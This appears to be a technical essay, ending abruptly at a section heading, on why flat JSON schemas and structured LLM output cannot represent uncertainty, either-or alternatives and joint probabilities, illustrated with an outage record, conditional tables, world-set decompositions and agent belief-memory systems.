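# What fixed schemas cannot represent: uncertainty, disjunction, hypotheticals and justification

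## Records, schemas and the situations they leave open

People who build systems around large language models often want output more regular than prose, such as a table row, a running list of the state of a task, or a completed form. A schema is the fixed list of fields that such a form may have, with the type of value each field accepts, and a record is one filled-in instance of a schema. Records suit programs, which can look up a field by name and test its value. They also suit an overseer, the person or program that reads the record to check the model's reasoning. But they are a poor fit when a reasoner is unsure, knows that one of two things is true but not which, is trying out an assumption, or has noticed something for which no field exists. Database theorists and logicians met this difficulty decades before language models existed, and much of what they worked out applies to the formats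 that developers use now.

### How a model writes, and how a schema restricts it

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, the system draws a token, and the step repeats with that token added. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. It can affect the answer because later tokens depend on earlier ones. Developers first elicited it with worked examples in the prompt or, as Jin and Lu recount in *Tab-CoT* (2023), with an instruction as short as "let's think step by step".

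Suppose that a developer wants a report on a computer outage in a form that other software can read. The schema might have four fields: an incident number, which must be a whole number; a cause, which must be "database" or "network"; a host (the machine at fault), which must be "A" or "B"; and the minutes of downtime, which must be a number. In JSON, a common text format for data, one record under this schema looks like this:

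```json
{
  "incident": 4172,
  "cause": "database",
  "host": "A",
  "minutes_down": 38
}
```

Developers commonly write such schemas in JSON Schema, a language that can fix the type of each property, the length of a list or the pattern that a string must match, as Geng, Cooper and colleagues explain in *JSONSchemaBench* (2025). Structured output is model output that must follow a schema. The developer can ask for it in the prompt, which doesn't guarantee compliance, or enforce it by constrained decoding, which at each step blocks every token that would break the format. A program called a grammar engine tracks what has been written so far and works out which tokens may come next. It then sets the scores of all the others to minus infinity, so that softmax gives them a probability of zero. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) describes this procedure for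 JSON.

When the text has reached the opening quotation mark after "cause", the model might give a probability of 0.3 to "database", 0.2 to "network" and the remaining 0.5 to openings such as "either" or "unclear". The mask removes the last group, and the remaining probabilities scale up to 0.6 for "database" and 0.4 for "network". The finished record will contain one of these two words and will look the same as if the model had given that word a probability of 1. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes how an active JSON Schema grammar makes any sequence of tokens outside the grammar unreachable. The paper is about models that can no longer call their tools, but the same applies to a hedge outside the grammar.

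Developers get only a narrow guarantee in return. According to *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), it covers the decoding procedure, so any completed string fits the grammar, but not whether the content is correct or the output ever finishes. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that a JSON response can conform to its schema and be factually false. When Geng and colleagues tested six engines on schemas from real software, the best engine supported twice as many schemas as the worst, and the commercial providers appeared to have implemented only the JSON Schema features they could support reliably. A designer who writes a richer schema therefore cannot assume that the decoder will enforce it.

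### Why tables and state records serve as scratchpads

A schema can structure a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. Jin and Lu gave a model a table header with the columns "step", "subquestion", "process" and "result" and let it fill in the rows. In their opening example, the table used 28 words, compared with 140 for an ordinary chain of thought. But the header fixed only the layout, since the model could write anything in the "process" column and no program checked the cells.

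*Table as Thought* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2025) added the testing. The model first designs a schema for the problem, then fills in rows until a check finds the table complete and correct. The model does most of this checking itself, but in one variant the surrounding system evaluates rules called "Auto-Check Constraints" without calling the model. For a trip with a budget, the schema gets a numeric cost column and a rule that the column's sum may not exceed the budget. These rules did not produce better travel plans in the experiments, so the reason to use them is what they let an outsider verify.

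One itinerary in the paper covers three days between Oakland and Tucson on a budget of $1,400, with daily costs of $270, $61 and $68. A program can confirm that each cost is a number, that no day lacks a field and that the total, $399, is within the budget. But the traveller flies to Tucson on the first day and makes the nearly thirteen-hour drive back on the third, and no field accounts for the car.

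The choice of fields also determines which gaps a program can detect. When the model designed its own schema, it tended to write a single field for "Dining Options" and then often planned one meal a day. With separate fields for breakfast, lunch and dinner, a program can detect when lunch is missing.

In longer tasks, the record holds the current state of the work. *SKILL.state* (Badhe, Tiwari and Chung, 2026) gives an agent (a model that acts through software over many steps) only its instructions, the current state and the latest observation. The agent writes its reasoning, a proposed change to the state and an action. A program validates the change and merges it into the state, and the reasoning is permanently discarded. In a simulated warehouse of 500 shelves, this agent scored 0.94 over 200 steps and used about 122,000 tokens, while an agent that kept its whole transcript scored 0.74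 and used 2.6 million. However, the warehouse is close to an ideal case for a record, because every shelf holds exactly one item or nothing. Every field therefore has a definite value, and the observations normally reveal it.

Other designs make changes to the state easier to follow. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026), the model writes only typed edits, each matched to one action, and ordinary code replays them to rebuild the state, so facts that no edit touches carry over unchanged. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives each task requirement a status of PENDING, VERIFIED or INVALIDATED. Only a separate verifier can change that status, based on evidence, so an agent cannot declare its own work finished. Such checks still depend on someone having thought of the right one. When Badhe and colleagues ran a smaller open model in the warehouse,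 68% of its errors came from updates that accidentally overwrote or deleted existing entries. A check on types alone would miss such an update, because the remaining state can still be well formed.

### Two worlds and one record

Suppose an agent investigates the outage using a record with only the fields "cause" and "host". The logs rule out every explanation except a database fault on host A and a network fault on host B. Logicians would say that two possible worlds remain. A possible world is one complete way things could be, in which every field has a definite value. A fully filled record describes only one of the agent's two possible worlds.

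The textbook chapter *Incomplete Information* builds the database theory of missing knowledge on this idea. It defines an incomplete database as a set of possible worlds, and treats whatever the machine stores as a representation of that set. A good representation allows exactly the worlds that the evidence allows. The outage record does poorly by this standard, even if the schema permits blanks (read as "some value, not known which") and lists (read as "one of these"):

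| What the agent writes | Worlds the record allows |
|---|---|
| cause: database; host: A | Database fault on A. The network fault on B is lost. |
| cause: blank; host: A | Database fault on A and network fault on A. The second contradicts the evidence, and the network fault on B is lost. |
| both fields blank | All four combinations, including two that the evidence rules out. |
| cause: database or network; host: A or B | The same four combinations. |

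The evidence ties the two fields together, and a record that treats each field separately has nowhere to keep the tie.

The chapter also proves that an ordinary query on an incomplete simple table can have an answer that no simple table can represent, even when nobody has tried to record an "or". Simple tables can express ignorance only as an unknown value in a cell. Suppose one incident in a table has an unknown cause and all the others have database faults, and a query asks for every incident with the cause "network". The answer has one row in the worlds where the unknown cause is "network" and is empty in the rest. No simple table can represent both outcomes, because a table with no rows excludes the worlds with an answer and a table with a row excludes the worlds without one.

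Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, explain why anyone would accept such a limit. In their account the expressive power of a logical language determines "not so much what can be said, but what can be left unsaid". A map has little of that power: it cannot show that a river passes through one of two distant towns without showing which. A database has as little, and gains from it. To learn how many courses the computer science department offers, a program counts the matching rows and finds two, csc248 and csc373. (The count holds for the world only on the assumption that the table lists every course.)

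Adding two less definite facts makes the answer three. The first is that csc148 or csc149 or both are computer science courses, and the second is that no computer science course except csc373 has an odd number. The second fact rules out csc149, so csc148 must be a computer science course. Counting rows can't produce this answer, because it depends on reasoning by elimination. Stenning and Oberlander (1997), in *A cognitive theory of graphical and linguistic reasoning*, similarly propose that diagrams are easier to process because they limit abstraction. The overseer can easily check sums and missing entries because the record leaves nothing open, and any extension that lets the agent leave something open will make some of those checks harder.

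### Three senses of "cannot represent"

People who complain that a schema cannot represent something may mean quite different things, and the remedies differ too.

Sometimes the schema has no place for the content. The original outage schema accepts two words for the cause and two letters for the host, and no combination of legal values represents exactly the two remaining worlds. For a set of hacking exercises, Badhe and colleagues used a state with five fields: discovered flags, tested hypotheses, active files, the working directory and a summary of commands. It has no field for hypotheses that are still open. Such cases require a new field or a new type of value, and someone has to foresee the need for it.

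In other cases the schema has a field, but nobody has defined what an entry in it means. If the outage schema permits a blank, an empty "cause" might mean that the agent has not looked yet, that it looked and found two candidates, or that there was no outage. *Incomplete Information* distinguishes the car that John bought, which exists although we do not know which one it is, from the spouse of an unmarried person, who does not exist. Lists can be ambiguous too. The entry "database, network" could report two faults or two suspects, and the table above settled which only by stipulation. The Tucson itinerary has a dash under breakfast, lunch and dinner on the day of the long drive, and a reader cannot tell whether the traveller will skip those meals or the model found no restaurant. Crawford and Kuipers (1991), crediting Woods (1975), warn that without a clear semantics one can never be sure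 what an expression represents or which conclusions follow from it. A written convention can settle this without adding a field, provided that the model and the checking program both follow it.

In other cases the schema has a place for the content and gives it a meaning, but the record can become too large. The agent could have a field that lists every remaining world in full, and for the outage the list has two entries. If the agent is handling thirty incidents at once, with two explanations for each, thirty short lists are enough as long as the incidents are independent. If they are linked, as the cause and the host are in the outage, the designer may have to list whole worlds, and there can be 2 to the power of 30 of them, more than a billion. A checker that works through the cases one by one would have the same number to check. Brachman and Levesque (2005) give the same count for systems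 of equations with thirty either-or choices.

The designer can avoid the long list by letting the field hold a formula, such as "(cause = database and host = A) or (cause = network and host = B)". This is compact, but the field now contains its own language. A program that has only the schema can confirm that the entry is a string, but it needs a parser and a reasoning procedure to determine what the entry allows. Conditional tables, in which each row carries a logical condition, are a disciplined version of this approach.

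A free-text field accepts any string, so an agent can store almost anything in it, but an overseer's program may be unable to check what the text means. Models add such fields without being asked. Schemas that OpenAI's models designed for Sun and colleagues included columns headed "Notes/Preferences" and "Notes/Comments". Suppose an agent writes "database on A or network on B, cannot tell yet" under "notes". The program can confirm that the note is present and is a string, but it cannot detect that the note contradicts an entry of "database" in the field above. If a later test clears host A, a program that stores the two possibilities as data can eliminate one and report a network fault on host B. If the possibilities are only in the note, the record stays the same until a person or another model reads it and draws the conclusion.

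## Recording that one of several things is true

Database theorists have developed four ways to store alternatives: the blank, the set of candidate values, the named unknown and the conditional table. Each can represent more sets of possible worlds than the one before it, but this also makes the record harder to query. Only the conditional table represents the outage correctly.

### Blanks and candidate sets

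A program lists the worlds that a table allows by replacing each blank, or null, with a value that the field accepts, choosing each value independently. A candidate set (a list read as "one of these") limits the replacements, so an entry of {A, B} excludes any third host. Green and Tannen (2006) point out in *Models for Incomplete and Probabilistic Information* that a table with candidate sets is equivalent to a table of blanks in which each blank has its own finite list of permitted values.

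For the outage, candidate sets in both fields allow four worlds, although the evidence leaves two. Counting shows how often this happens. Two fields with two values each have four combinations, so there are 2^4 − 1 = 15 non-empty sets of worlds that an agent might need to record. Each field has only three non-empty candidate sets, and together the two fields give 3 × 3 = 9 possible records. The other six sets of worlds have no record at all. If k fields accept n1, n2, … nk values, the numbers are:

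```
sets of worlds that candidate sets express:   (2^n1 − 1) × (2^n2 − 1) × … × (2^nk − 1)
all non-empty sets of worlds:                 2^(n1 × n2 × … × nk) − 1
```

The proof uses the fact that a record with candidate sets allows every combination of one candidate from each field. Collecting the values that occur in each field across the resulting worlds recovers the candidate sets. Different records therefore allow different sets of worlds, so counting the records counts the sets they express. A record can express a particular set of worlds exactly when combining the values that occur in each field produces no new worlds. For the outage, the combinations include two new worlds, a database fault on B and a network fault on A, so no record can express that set.

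With three two-valued fields, candidate sets can express 27 of 255 sets of worlds, and with five they can express 243 of about 4.3 billion. These proportions would overstate the problem if evidence rarely tied one field to another, but the six missing sets in the outage example are ordinary. Two of them tie each cause to one host, as the logs do. Each of the other four excludes a single combination. For example, excluding a network fault on A means "the cause is the database or the host is B". Candidate sets can express an "or" between values of one field, but not an "or" that joins the two fields.

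Antova, Koch and Olteanu give an example from data cleaning in *World-set Decompositions*. On two handwritten census forms, Smith's social security number could be 185 or 785, and Brown's could be 185 or 186. Smith's marital status has two possible readings and Brown's has four. A candidate set for each field represents these 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 worlds exactly. But two people can't share a social security number, so the eight worlds in which both have 185 must be removed, and no choice of candidate sets can represent the remaining 24.

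### Named unknowns

When entries share the same unknown value, it is enough to give that value a name and use the name in each entry. *Incomplete Information in Relational Databases* (Imieliński and Lipski, 1984) gives a timetable that lists a databases course on Monday and Thursday, with x as the teacher both times, to show that the same unknown person teaches on both days. Two blanks could not express that, because a program may fill them with different names. An agent could likewise write x under "host" in two incident records to report that one unidentified machine caused both.

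Repeating an unknown doesn't help with the outage, because it makes two entries equal, whereas the evidence links "database" to "A", which are different values in different fields. Green and Tannen give a small example of the problem, a row that is either (1, 2) or (2, 1). Using a separate unknown in each position also allows (1, 1) and (2, 2), while using the same unknown in both allows only those two. No table of named unknowns represents exactly the two intended worlds, even if each unknown is limited to a finite list of values.

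A developer could work around this by using the code 1 for both "database" and "A", and the code 2 for both "network" and "B". An x in both fields would then allow exactly the right two worlds. However, the developer would have to know the pairing when choosing the codes, and the next incident might pair the network with host A.

### The conditional table

Imieliński and Lipski's conditional table adds a column in which each row carries a logical condition on the unknowns. This one represents the outage correctly:

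| Incident | Cause | Host | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4172 | database | A | x = 1 |
| 4172 | network | B | x ≠ 1 |

To obtain a world, a program picks a value for x, keeps the rows whose conditions are true and deletes the others. If x is 1, the database fault on A remains. For any other value, the network fault on B remains. The unknown x describes nothing in the computer room, and its only purpose is to make the two rows exclude each other. (The table allows exactly two worlds on the assumption that it lists every fault. If a missing row could still be true, both faults might have occurred.)

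If a test clears host A, the program adds the condition x ≠ 1 to the whole table. The condition on the database row is now false in every remaining world, so the program removes that row. The condition on the network row is true in every remaining world, so the program deletes the condition and reports a network fault on host B, without having to read a note.

Green and Tannen prove that conditional tables can represent any finite set of worlds, even if every unknown is a switch that is either on or off and appears only in conditions. Their construction numbers the worlds in binary and gives each row the code of its world. Suppose that a network fault on A is a third possible explanation. Two switches, s and t, are enough:

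| Cause | Host | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| database | A | not s and not t |
| network | B | not s and t |
| network | A | s |

Two switches have four settings, and the last world takes the two that the others don't use. Using switches alone makes the table longer. One row with six fields, each with ten possible values, represents a million worlds. If unknowns may appear only in the conditions, the same information needs a million rows. Imieliński and Lipski's tables avoid this by letting unknowns appear in the ordinary fields as well. Green and Tannen's probabilistic version also gives each value of an unknown a probability.

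### Tables that can hold their own answers

A format that can represent the evidence may still be unable to represent the answer to a query. The strict requirement is that the answer table should allow exactly the worlds obtained by running the query in each original world. Simple tables fail this requirement even when the query just selects every incident with the cause "network". Imieliński and Lipski thought the requirement usually could not be met and proposed a weaker one. The answer table must give the correct certain answers, meaning the rows present in every world, both immediately and after any further query of the permitted kinds.

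The phrase "after any further query" means that a saved answer may have to include rows with blanks. Suppose the only record is incident 4172, with the cause "database" and a blank host, and a program queries for all database incidents. No complete row is certain, since the host is unknown. But if the program saved an empty answer instead of the row with its blank, a second query for the incident numbers alone would find nothing, although 4172 is certainly a database incident.

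Blanks pass the weaker test if queries only select rows and drop columns, but fail if queries can also combine tables. Suppose the only record is for incident 4172, its cause is blank, and a program saves two lists, one of incidents caused by the database and one of all the others. Neither list can safely include 4172, so both are empty. Their union is empty too, although 4172 belongs to one of the lists in every world. Imieliński and Lipski use an example of this form to prove that no tables of blanks could avoid this failure.

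Named unknowns handle unions and joins (which match the rows of two tables on a shared column). A program can treat each unknown as an ordinary value and run the query as usual, so Imieliński and Lipski find this format the most appealing in practice. It does not work when a query contains "not". In their counterexample, adapted to the outage, hosts A and B are in rack 3 and run the same unknown software version, y. Host A fails on version 7, and host B fails on every other version. A query for failing hosts returns exactly one row in each world, always for a host in rack 3.

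A table of named unknowns cannot hold this answer. Entering either A or B as the host would make the table false in some worlds. Leaving the host unknown would lose the fact that it must be one of these two, so a further query for racks with a failure of A or B would find nothing. The query introduced this "or", which was not in the original table. Blanks, the weaker format, do pass the test for this kind of query. Imieliński and Lipski explain that a richer format also allows richer inputs, whose answers may need a still more expressive format.

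Conditional tables pass the strict test for all the standard operations. Selecting the rows with the cause "network" from the outage table leaves one row, (network, B), with the condition x ≠ 1, so the answer is empty exactly when x is 1. A program that drops columns merges identical rows and joins their conditions with "or". A difference keeps a row of one table on the condition that it matches no row of the other. Lecture slides by Olteanu, also titled *Incomplete Information*, summarise which operations each format supports:

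| Format | Answer preserves every world for | Answer preserves certain rows for |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks | dropping columns | dropping columns, selection |
| Named unknowns | dropping columns, union | dropping columns, union, join, selection without "not" |
| Conditional tables | all of these and difference | all of these and difference |

### Answers that hold in every case

The database language SQL handles blanks by a different method, and it can miss certain answers. SQL uses three truth values: true, false and unknown. Comparing a blank with anything gives unknown, and a query returns only the rows for which its condition is true. Suppose that the cause of incident 4172 is blank and a program asks for incidents where

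```sql
cause = 'database' OR cause <> 'database'
```

Each half of the condition is unknown, and SQL evaluates "unknown or unknown" as unknown, so the query leaves out 4172 even though the condition is true whatever the cause was. SQL misses this because it evaluates the two halves separately, without checking whether each possible value of the blank would make at least one of them true.

Programmers can add "OR cause IS NULL" to bring the row back, but in other queries this kind of fix returns too many rows. In an example from Olteanu's slides, a search for people whose room number is above 226 leaves out everyone whose room is unknown. Accepting blank rooms as well brings them all in, so the result mixes people who certainly qualify with people who might. Imieliński and Lipski's rule is to keep a row if the condition is true whatever values replace the row's blanks. To apply it, a program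 fills in the known values and tests whether the rest of the condition is a tautology, meaning that it is always true. No known method does this quickly in every case for conditions that freely combine "and", "or" and "not".

The rule is a form of reasoning by cases. A conclusion follows from an "or" statement only if it follows from each alternative. Both hosts are in rack 3, so the failed machine is certain to be in rack 3 whether the database failed on A or the network failed on B. "The failed machine is A" holds in only one of the two cases, so it is possible but not certain.

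Each further two-way alternative can double the work, because n independent alternatives give 2^n cases. A question about one incident needs only the two cases for that incident, but whether one technician can handle all the open incidents may depend on every combination. The textbook chapter *Incomplete Information* names this combinatorial explosion as the main difficulty with databases that accept "or" statements. A database that contains only "Q(a) or Q(b)" has two minimal models, one in which Q holds of a and one in which it holds of b, and a program that applies rules to the database has to work through both.

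### What the extra power costs

Abiteboul, Kanellakis and Grahne studied how hard it is to answer basic questions about the different classes of table as the tables grow. Antova and colleagues draw on that work in their comparison, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the table's size. "Hard" means that the problem is complete for the class NP or its counterpart coNP, and every known method for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

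| Question | Named unknowns | Conditional tables |
|---|---|---|
| Is this row possible? | fast | hard |
| Is this row certain? | fast | hard |
| Is this whole table one of the worlds? | hard | hard |
| Is this whole table the only world? | fast | hard |
| Is this row possible, or certain, in the answer to a query without "not"? | fast | hard |
| Is this row possible, or certain, in the answer to any standard query? | hard | hard |

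When a table's named unknowns can take unlimited values, a program finds the certain rows by discarding every row that contains an unknown. In a conditional table, the same row can appear many times with different conditions, and it is certain if, in every world, at least one of those conditions is true. The program then has to check whether a long list of conditions joined by "or" is a tautology, the same problem that arose with SQL.

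The comparison allows "or" and "not" in each condition, while the textbook chapter allows only equalities and inequalities joined by "and". With that restriction, a program can quickly check whether a row is possible by looking for a contradiction in one condition at a time. Checking whether a row is certain is still hard, because a row repeated under different conditions is present if any of them holds, which amounts to an "or".

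Queries over tables with blanks can also be hard to answer. *Incomplete Information* shows how to encode a map-colouring puzzle in a table with blanks. Each row is a link between two points, with a blank for the colour of each end. A fixed query checks that the two ends have different colours and that every point has the same colour wherever it occurs. The query can produce a particular answer only if three colours are enough for the whole map, and deciding that is NP-complete.

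All these results describe the worst case as tables grow without limit. A computer can check the 4,096 cases of a record with twelve open two-way alternatives almost instantly, so an agent's state record may never grow large enough for these results to matter in practice. A human overseer who has to read the record would struggle at much smaller sizes.

### Storing independent alternatives separately

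Often most of the alternatives have nothing to do with each other, and a format can exploit this. A world-set decomposition, the format that Antova and colleagues study, splits the uncertain fields into groups called components. Each component lists the joint possibilities for its own fields, and a program obtains a world by choosing one line from every component. For the census forms, one component holds the two social security numbers together:

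| Smith's number | Brown's number |
|---|---|
| 185 | 186 |
| 785 | 185 |
| 785 | 186 |

Smith's marital status has a component with two lines, Brown's has one with four, and each name has one with a single line. The eleven lines represent exactly the 24 worlds. The outage needs a component with two lines, (database, A) and (network, B). Sixty lines can represent thirty such independent outages, which give more than a billion worlds. Antova and colleagues report that an earlier prototype handled census data with up to 2 to the power of a million worlds, each several gigabytes in size.

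The savings disappear when evidence links the components. If the agent learns that at most one of two incidents was a network fault, it has to merge their components and list the three remaining combinations. When a chain of such findings links many incidents, the merged list can grow exponentially with the number of incidents. Antova and colleagues give a fast algorithm that finds the smallest decomposition of a given set of worlds, but updating the data may require a new decomposition.

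More compact storage can also make answers slower to compute. If a row's fields may sit in different components, even deciding whether the table could be empty is NP-complete. Any component can mark a row as absent, so a program has to find a combination of choices across all components that removes every row. Antova and colleagues therefore also define a version that keeps all the fields of a row in one component. Checking whether a row is possible or certain is then fast, as it is with named unknowns, although finding certain answers to queries remains hard. This version still needs only 60 lines for the thirty outages, because each incident is one row. It needs 24 for the census forms, because the shared rule about social security numbers puts both people's fields in a single component.

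### Whether conditional tables refute the "cannot"

A fixed schema can store the fact that one of several things is true if it includes a condition column. With this one extra field, a table can represent any finite set of worlds and the answer to any standard query. The schema can also define conditions as nested typed fields instead of strings, so that a program can check that each one is well formed.

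But the condition column works because its entries are logical formulas, and the simple checks that made records attractive no longer give the right results. The outage table has two rows for one incident, so if each row also listed 38 minutes of downtime, a program that added up the column would report 76. A condition such as "x = 1 and x ≠ 1" is well formed, but its row never holds. Two tables with different conditions can allow the same possible worlds, so an overseer who compares yesterday's record with today's cannot tell from the text alone whether anything changed. The claim that fixed schemas cannot represent disjunction is therefore true of flat records whose fields a program reads one by one, which is how developers usually write them. Richer tables can represent it, but they are harder to check.

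World-set decompositions weaken the theorist's opponent too, because they show that many cases need no formulas. Antova and colleagues describe their components as conditional tables whose formulas have been put into a normal form. A developer can copy the idea in plain JSON:

```json
{
  "incident": 4172,
  "alternatives": [
    {"cause": "database", "host": "A"},
    {"cause": "network", "host": "B"}
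  ],
  "minutes_down": 38
}
```

Here the "or" is expressed by a convention that exactly one entry under "alternatives" is true. Ordinary type checks apply to each entry, the downtime appears once, and a program that learns that host A is sound can delete the first alternative. For links within one record and a handful of explanations, this is probably the best trade-off among the formats discussed here. However, the developer has to foresee that the cause and the host might be linked, and the format can't express a link between two incidents unless the developer puts both in the same list. The theorems also concern only what a format can hold. If a model lists two explanations and omits a third, the record will still pass every check.

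## Recording how likely each possibility is

A list of alternatives gives no hint that one entry is likelier than another. Suppose the logs favour the database explanation, and the agent gives the two worlds probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The obvious extension of a flat record puts a probability beside each value of each field:

```json
{
  "incident": 4172,
  "cause": {"database": 0.6, "network": 0.4},
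  "host": {"A": 0.6, "B": 0.4}
}
```

Each of these numbers is correct on its own. But a program that needs the probability of a whole explanation has to multiply them, which gives the right result only if the fields are independent:

| Explanation | Agent's probability | Fields multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| database, A | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| network, B | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| database, B | 0 | 0.24 |
| network, A | 0 | 0.24 |

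Multiplying the probabilities gives a total of 0.48 to the combinations that the evidence excludes. A program could avoid this error by not multiplying, but it could then conclude very little. The same four numbers also fit a case in which a database fault on A has a probability of 0.2, each excluded combination has 0.4 and a network fault on B has zero.

New evidence can make the error worse. If a test clears host A, only the network fault on B remains possible. In the record above, the program sets A to 0 and B to 1, but the record gives it no basis for changing the cause, which stays at 0.6 for "database". The most likely explanation in the record is now a database fault on B, which the logs ruled out at the start.

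The agent needs to store the joint distribution, which is the probability of each complete combination. In JSON, the developer can add a "probability" to each entry under "alternatives". A type check validates each number separately, so other code must confirm that the probabilities add up to 1. When a test rules out host A, the program deletes the first entry and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, which gives the network fault on B a probability of 0.4/0.4 = 1.

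Putting a probability on each row of an ordinary table doesn't solve the problem. Green and Tannen describe a common version in which each row is present or absent independently of the others. With (database, A) at 0.6 and (network, B) at 0.4, both faults occur together with probability 0.24 and neither occurs with probability 0.24. This again gives a total probability of 0.48 to worlds that the evidence excludes.

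### Probabilistic conditional tables

Green and Tannen's own format is a conditional table in which each unknown has a probability distribution. For the outage, x is 1 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4, and the two rows keep their conditions, x = 1 and x ≠ 1. A world's probability is the total probability of the settings that produce it.

When rows share an unknown, its probabilities now apply to all of them. In Green and Tannen's example, Alice takes mathematics, physics or chemistry with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and Bob takes the same course as Alice if it is physics or chemistry. Both rows use the variable x for the course, so Bob is never in a different course from Alice. He is enrolled with probability 0.7, the probability that x is physics or chemistry.

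Green and Tannen prove that on/off switches are still enough when the worlds have probabilities. Suppose there are three possible worlds: a database fault on A with probability 0.5, a network fault on B with probability 0.3, and a network fault on A with probability 0.2. The first switch selects the first world with probability 0.5. If it is off, a second switch selects the second world with probability 0.3/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If both are off, the third world holds. The second world therefore has probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the third has 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Queries work as they do on ordinary conditional tables, and the switches' probabilities determine the probabilities of the answers. A query for network faults returns the last two rows, which cannot both hold, so the probability of a network fault is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

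The number of probabilities to store depends on how many of the uncertain facts depend on one another. If there is no restriction on which rows can occur together, a table with N possible rows has 2^N possible states, and a full list of their probabilities needs 2^N − 1 numbers. The outage table has four possible rows, so it needs 15. Thirty incidents with two possibilities each need only thirty probabilities if they are independent, but 2^30 − 1 if any may depend on any other. Probabilistic conditional tables save space when a designer can trace the dependencies to a few independent unknowns. Green and Tannen call the independence assumption "debatable" and suggest using conditional probabilities to relax it.

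They leave running time to later work, but results on ordinary conditional tables partly settle it. If every setting has a probability above zero, a row is possible exactly when its probability is above zero and certain exactly when its probability is 1. Computing the exact probability is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a row is possible or whether it is certain, and both are already hard for large conditional tables.

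### Scores for candidate conclusions

Recent language-model agents mostly store something looser than a joint distribution. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, give the example of an agent that sees a web service time out several times and records that the service has failed. The agent then avoids the service, so it never sees the evidence that would correct the entry. Their system, BeliefMem, instead saves several candidate conclusions about each attribute, such as the service's status, each with a number.

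The language model that reads an observation also estimates how strongly it supports each conclusion. A new conclusion enters the memory with that number, which the system first moves into the range 0.7 to 0.9 if it lies outside. Further support raises the score by a rule called noisy-OR:

```
new score = 1 − (1 − old score) × (1 − strength of new evidence), at most 0.99
```

The rule treats each piece of evidence as a separate chance to establish the conclusion, so the conclusion fails only if every piece fails. Suppose the system records "the service is down" at 0.8, then sees two more timeouts, each with a strength of 0.6. The score rises to 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.92 and then to 1 − 0.08 × 0.4 = 0.968. Then the service replies that the agent has sent too many requests. This supports a competing conclusion, so the system lowers the score for "the service is down" to 0.25, keeps the old score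 as history and adds "rate-limited" at, say, 0.9.

The two scores add up to 1.15, so they can't be probabilities of mutually exclusive explanations. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this and call them confidence scores for ranking and updating. They chose not to make the scores sum to 1 because new conclusions can appear at any time and they did not want a well-supported conclusion to score lower merely because it had many rivals.

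The rules also limit what a score can express. A first hint with a strength of 0.2 gets a score of 0.7, so the memory cannot record a weak first guess. A contradicted conclusion drops to 0.25 whether the contradiction was slight or decisive, and there is no score for "ruled out". Noisy-OR also treats repeated evidence as independent. A conclusion that starts at 0.7 reaches the 0.99 cap after five messages of strength 0.5, even if all five have the same origin. And since BeliefMem scores each attribute separately, a cause and a host stored as two attributes would lose their link, just as in the flat record. Storing the whole explanation as one attribute would preserve the link.

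The scores ranked the candidates fairly well. In tests on long conversations, the true conclusion ended with the highest score in 87.68% of cases. Liao and colleagues also tested BeliefMem with the model Qwen3-Next-80B in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks. Using half of the available stored experience, it completed 59.9% of tasks, against 54.0% for the best rival memory system, ReadAgent, and 22.4% without memory. Success fell to 51.8% when the agent no longer saw the candidates' probabilities on retrieval, and to 28.7% when the memory held single conclusions. The missing probabilities probably don't explain all of the second drop, because ReadAgent also stores single conclusions and completed nearly twice as many tasks.

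### One probability with written evidence

A yes-or-no question avoids the problem of linked fields, because if the probability of yes is p, the probability of no must be 1 − p. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes an agent for such questions that searches the web for up to ten steps. At each step, the model rewrites a JSON record with a machine-readable probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against (written in prose), and the questions still open.

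On 400 forecasting questions, Murphy compared this agent with one that had the same tools and search history but no such record. The comparison used the Brier Index, which is calculated by taking the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, subtracting its square root from 1 and multiplying by 100. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one that always answers 0.5 scores 50.

| Model | Without the record | Change with the record (95% interval) |
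|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.16 | +3.00 (1.95 to 4.25) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.26 | +1.99 (1.12 to 3.02) |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.18 | −0.42 (−0.86 to 0.002) |

Most of the improvement came from questions from prediction markets and similar forecasting sites. On those questions, repeated runs with the two Gemini models agreed much more closely when they kept the record, while the GPT-5.4 runs spread slightly further apart. Murphy does not know why GPT-5.4 did not benefit. The comparison added or removed the whole record, so it can't separate the effect of the number from that of the prose. In a smaller test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, an agent that kept only the latest record and search result scored 75.12, while one that kept its full history scored 72.72. The interval for the difference included zero, so the test gives no sign that the record left out much that the forecast needed.

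The model writes each new probability itself, and no formula connects that number to the evidence in the record. Murphy also tried a version in which a program could recompute the probability. For each possible outcome, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the search results would be if that outcome were true. The program added 0.5 to each rating, took the logarithm of the ratio of the two sums, multiplied it by a damping factor, and added the result to the log-odds of the forecast. With ratings of 8 for "yes" and 3 for "no" and a factor of 0.35, a forecast of 0.5 moves to about 0.58.

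On 80 questions, the best version of this method scored 65.73, compared with 70.38 for the model's own numbers and 63.08 for the starting forecasts alone. The method scored below the model's own numbers even though Murphy chose the damping factor on those same questions, which should have favoured the formula. In this test, an overseer who wanted arithmetic that a program could replay would have had to accept less accurate forecasts.

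Verbal labels are a coarser option. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent-BRACE, a system that represents the current state with levels of certainty and chooses actions on that basis. A program can check that a label comes from a fixed list, but it can't check that a set of labels is consistent, or combine "likely" with "fairly likely", unless a designer gives the labels numerical values.

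### Remembered facts against a distribution

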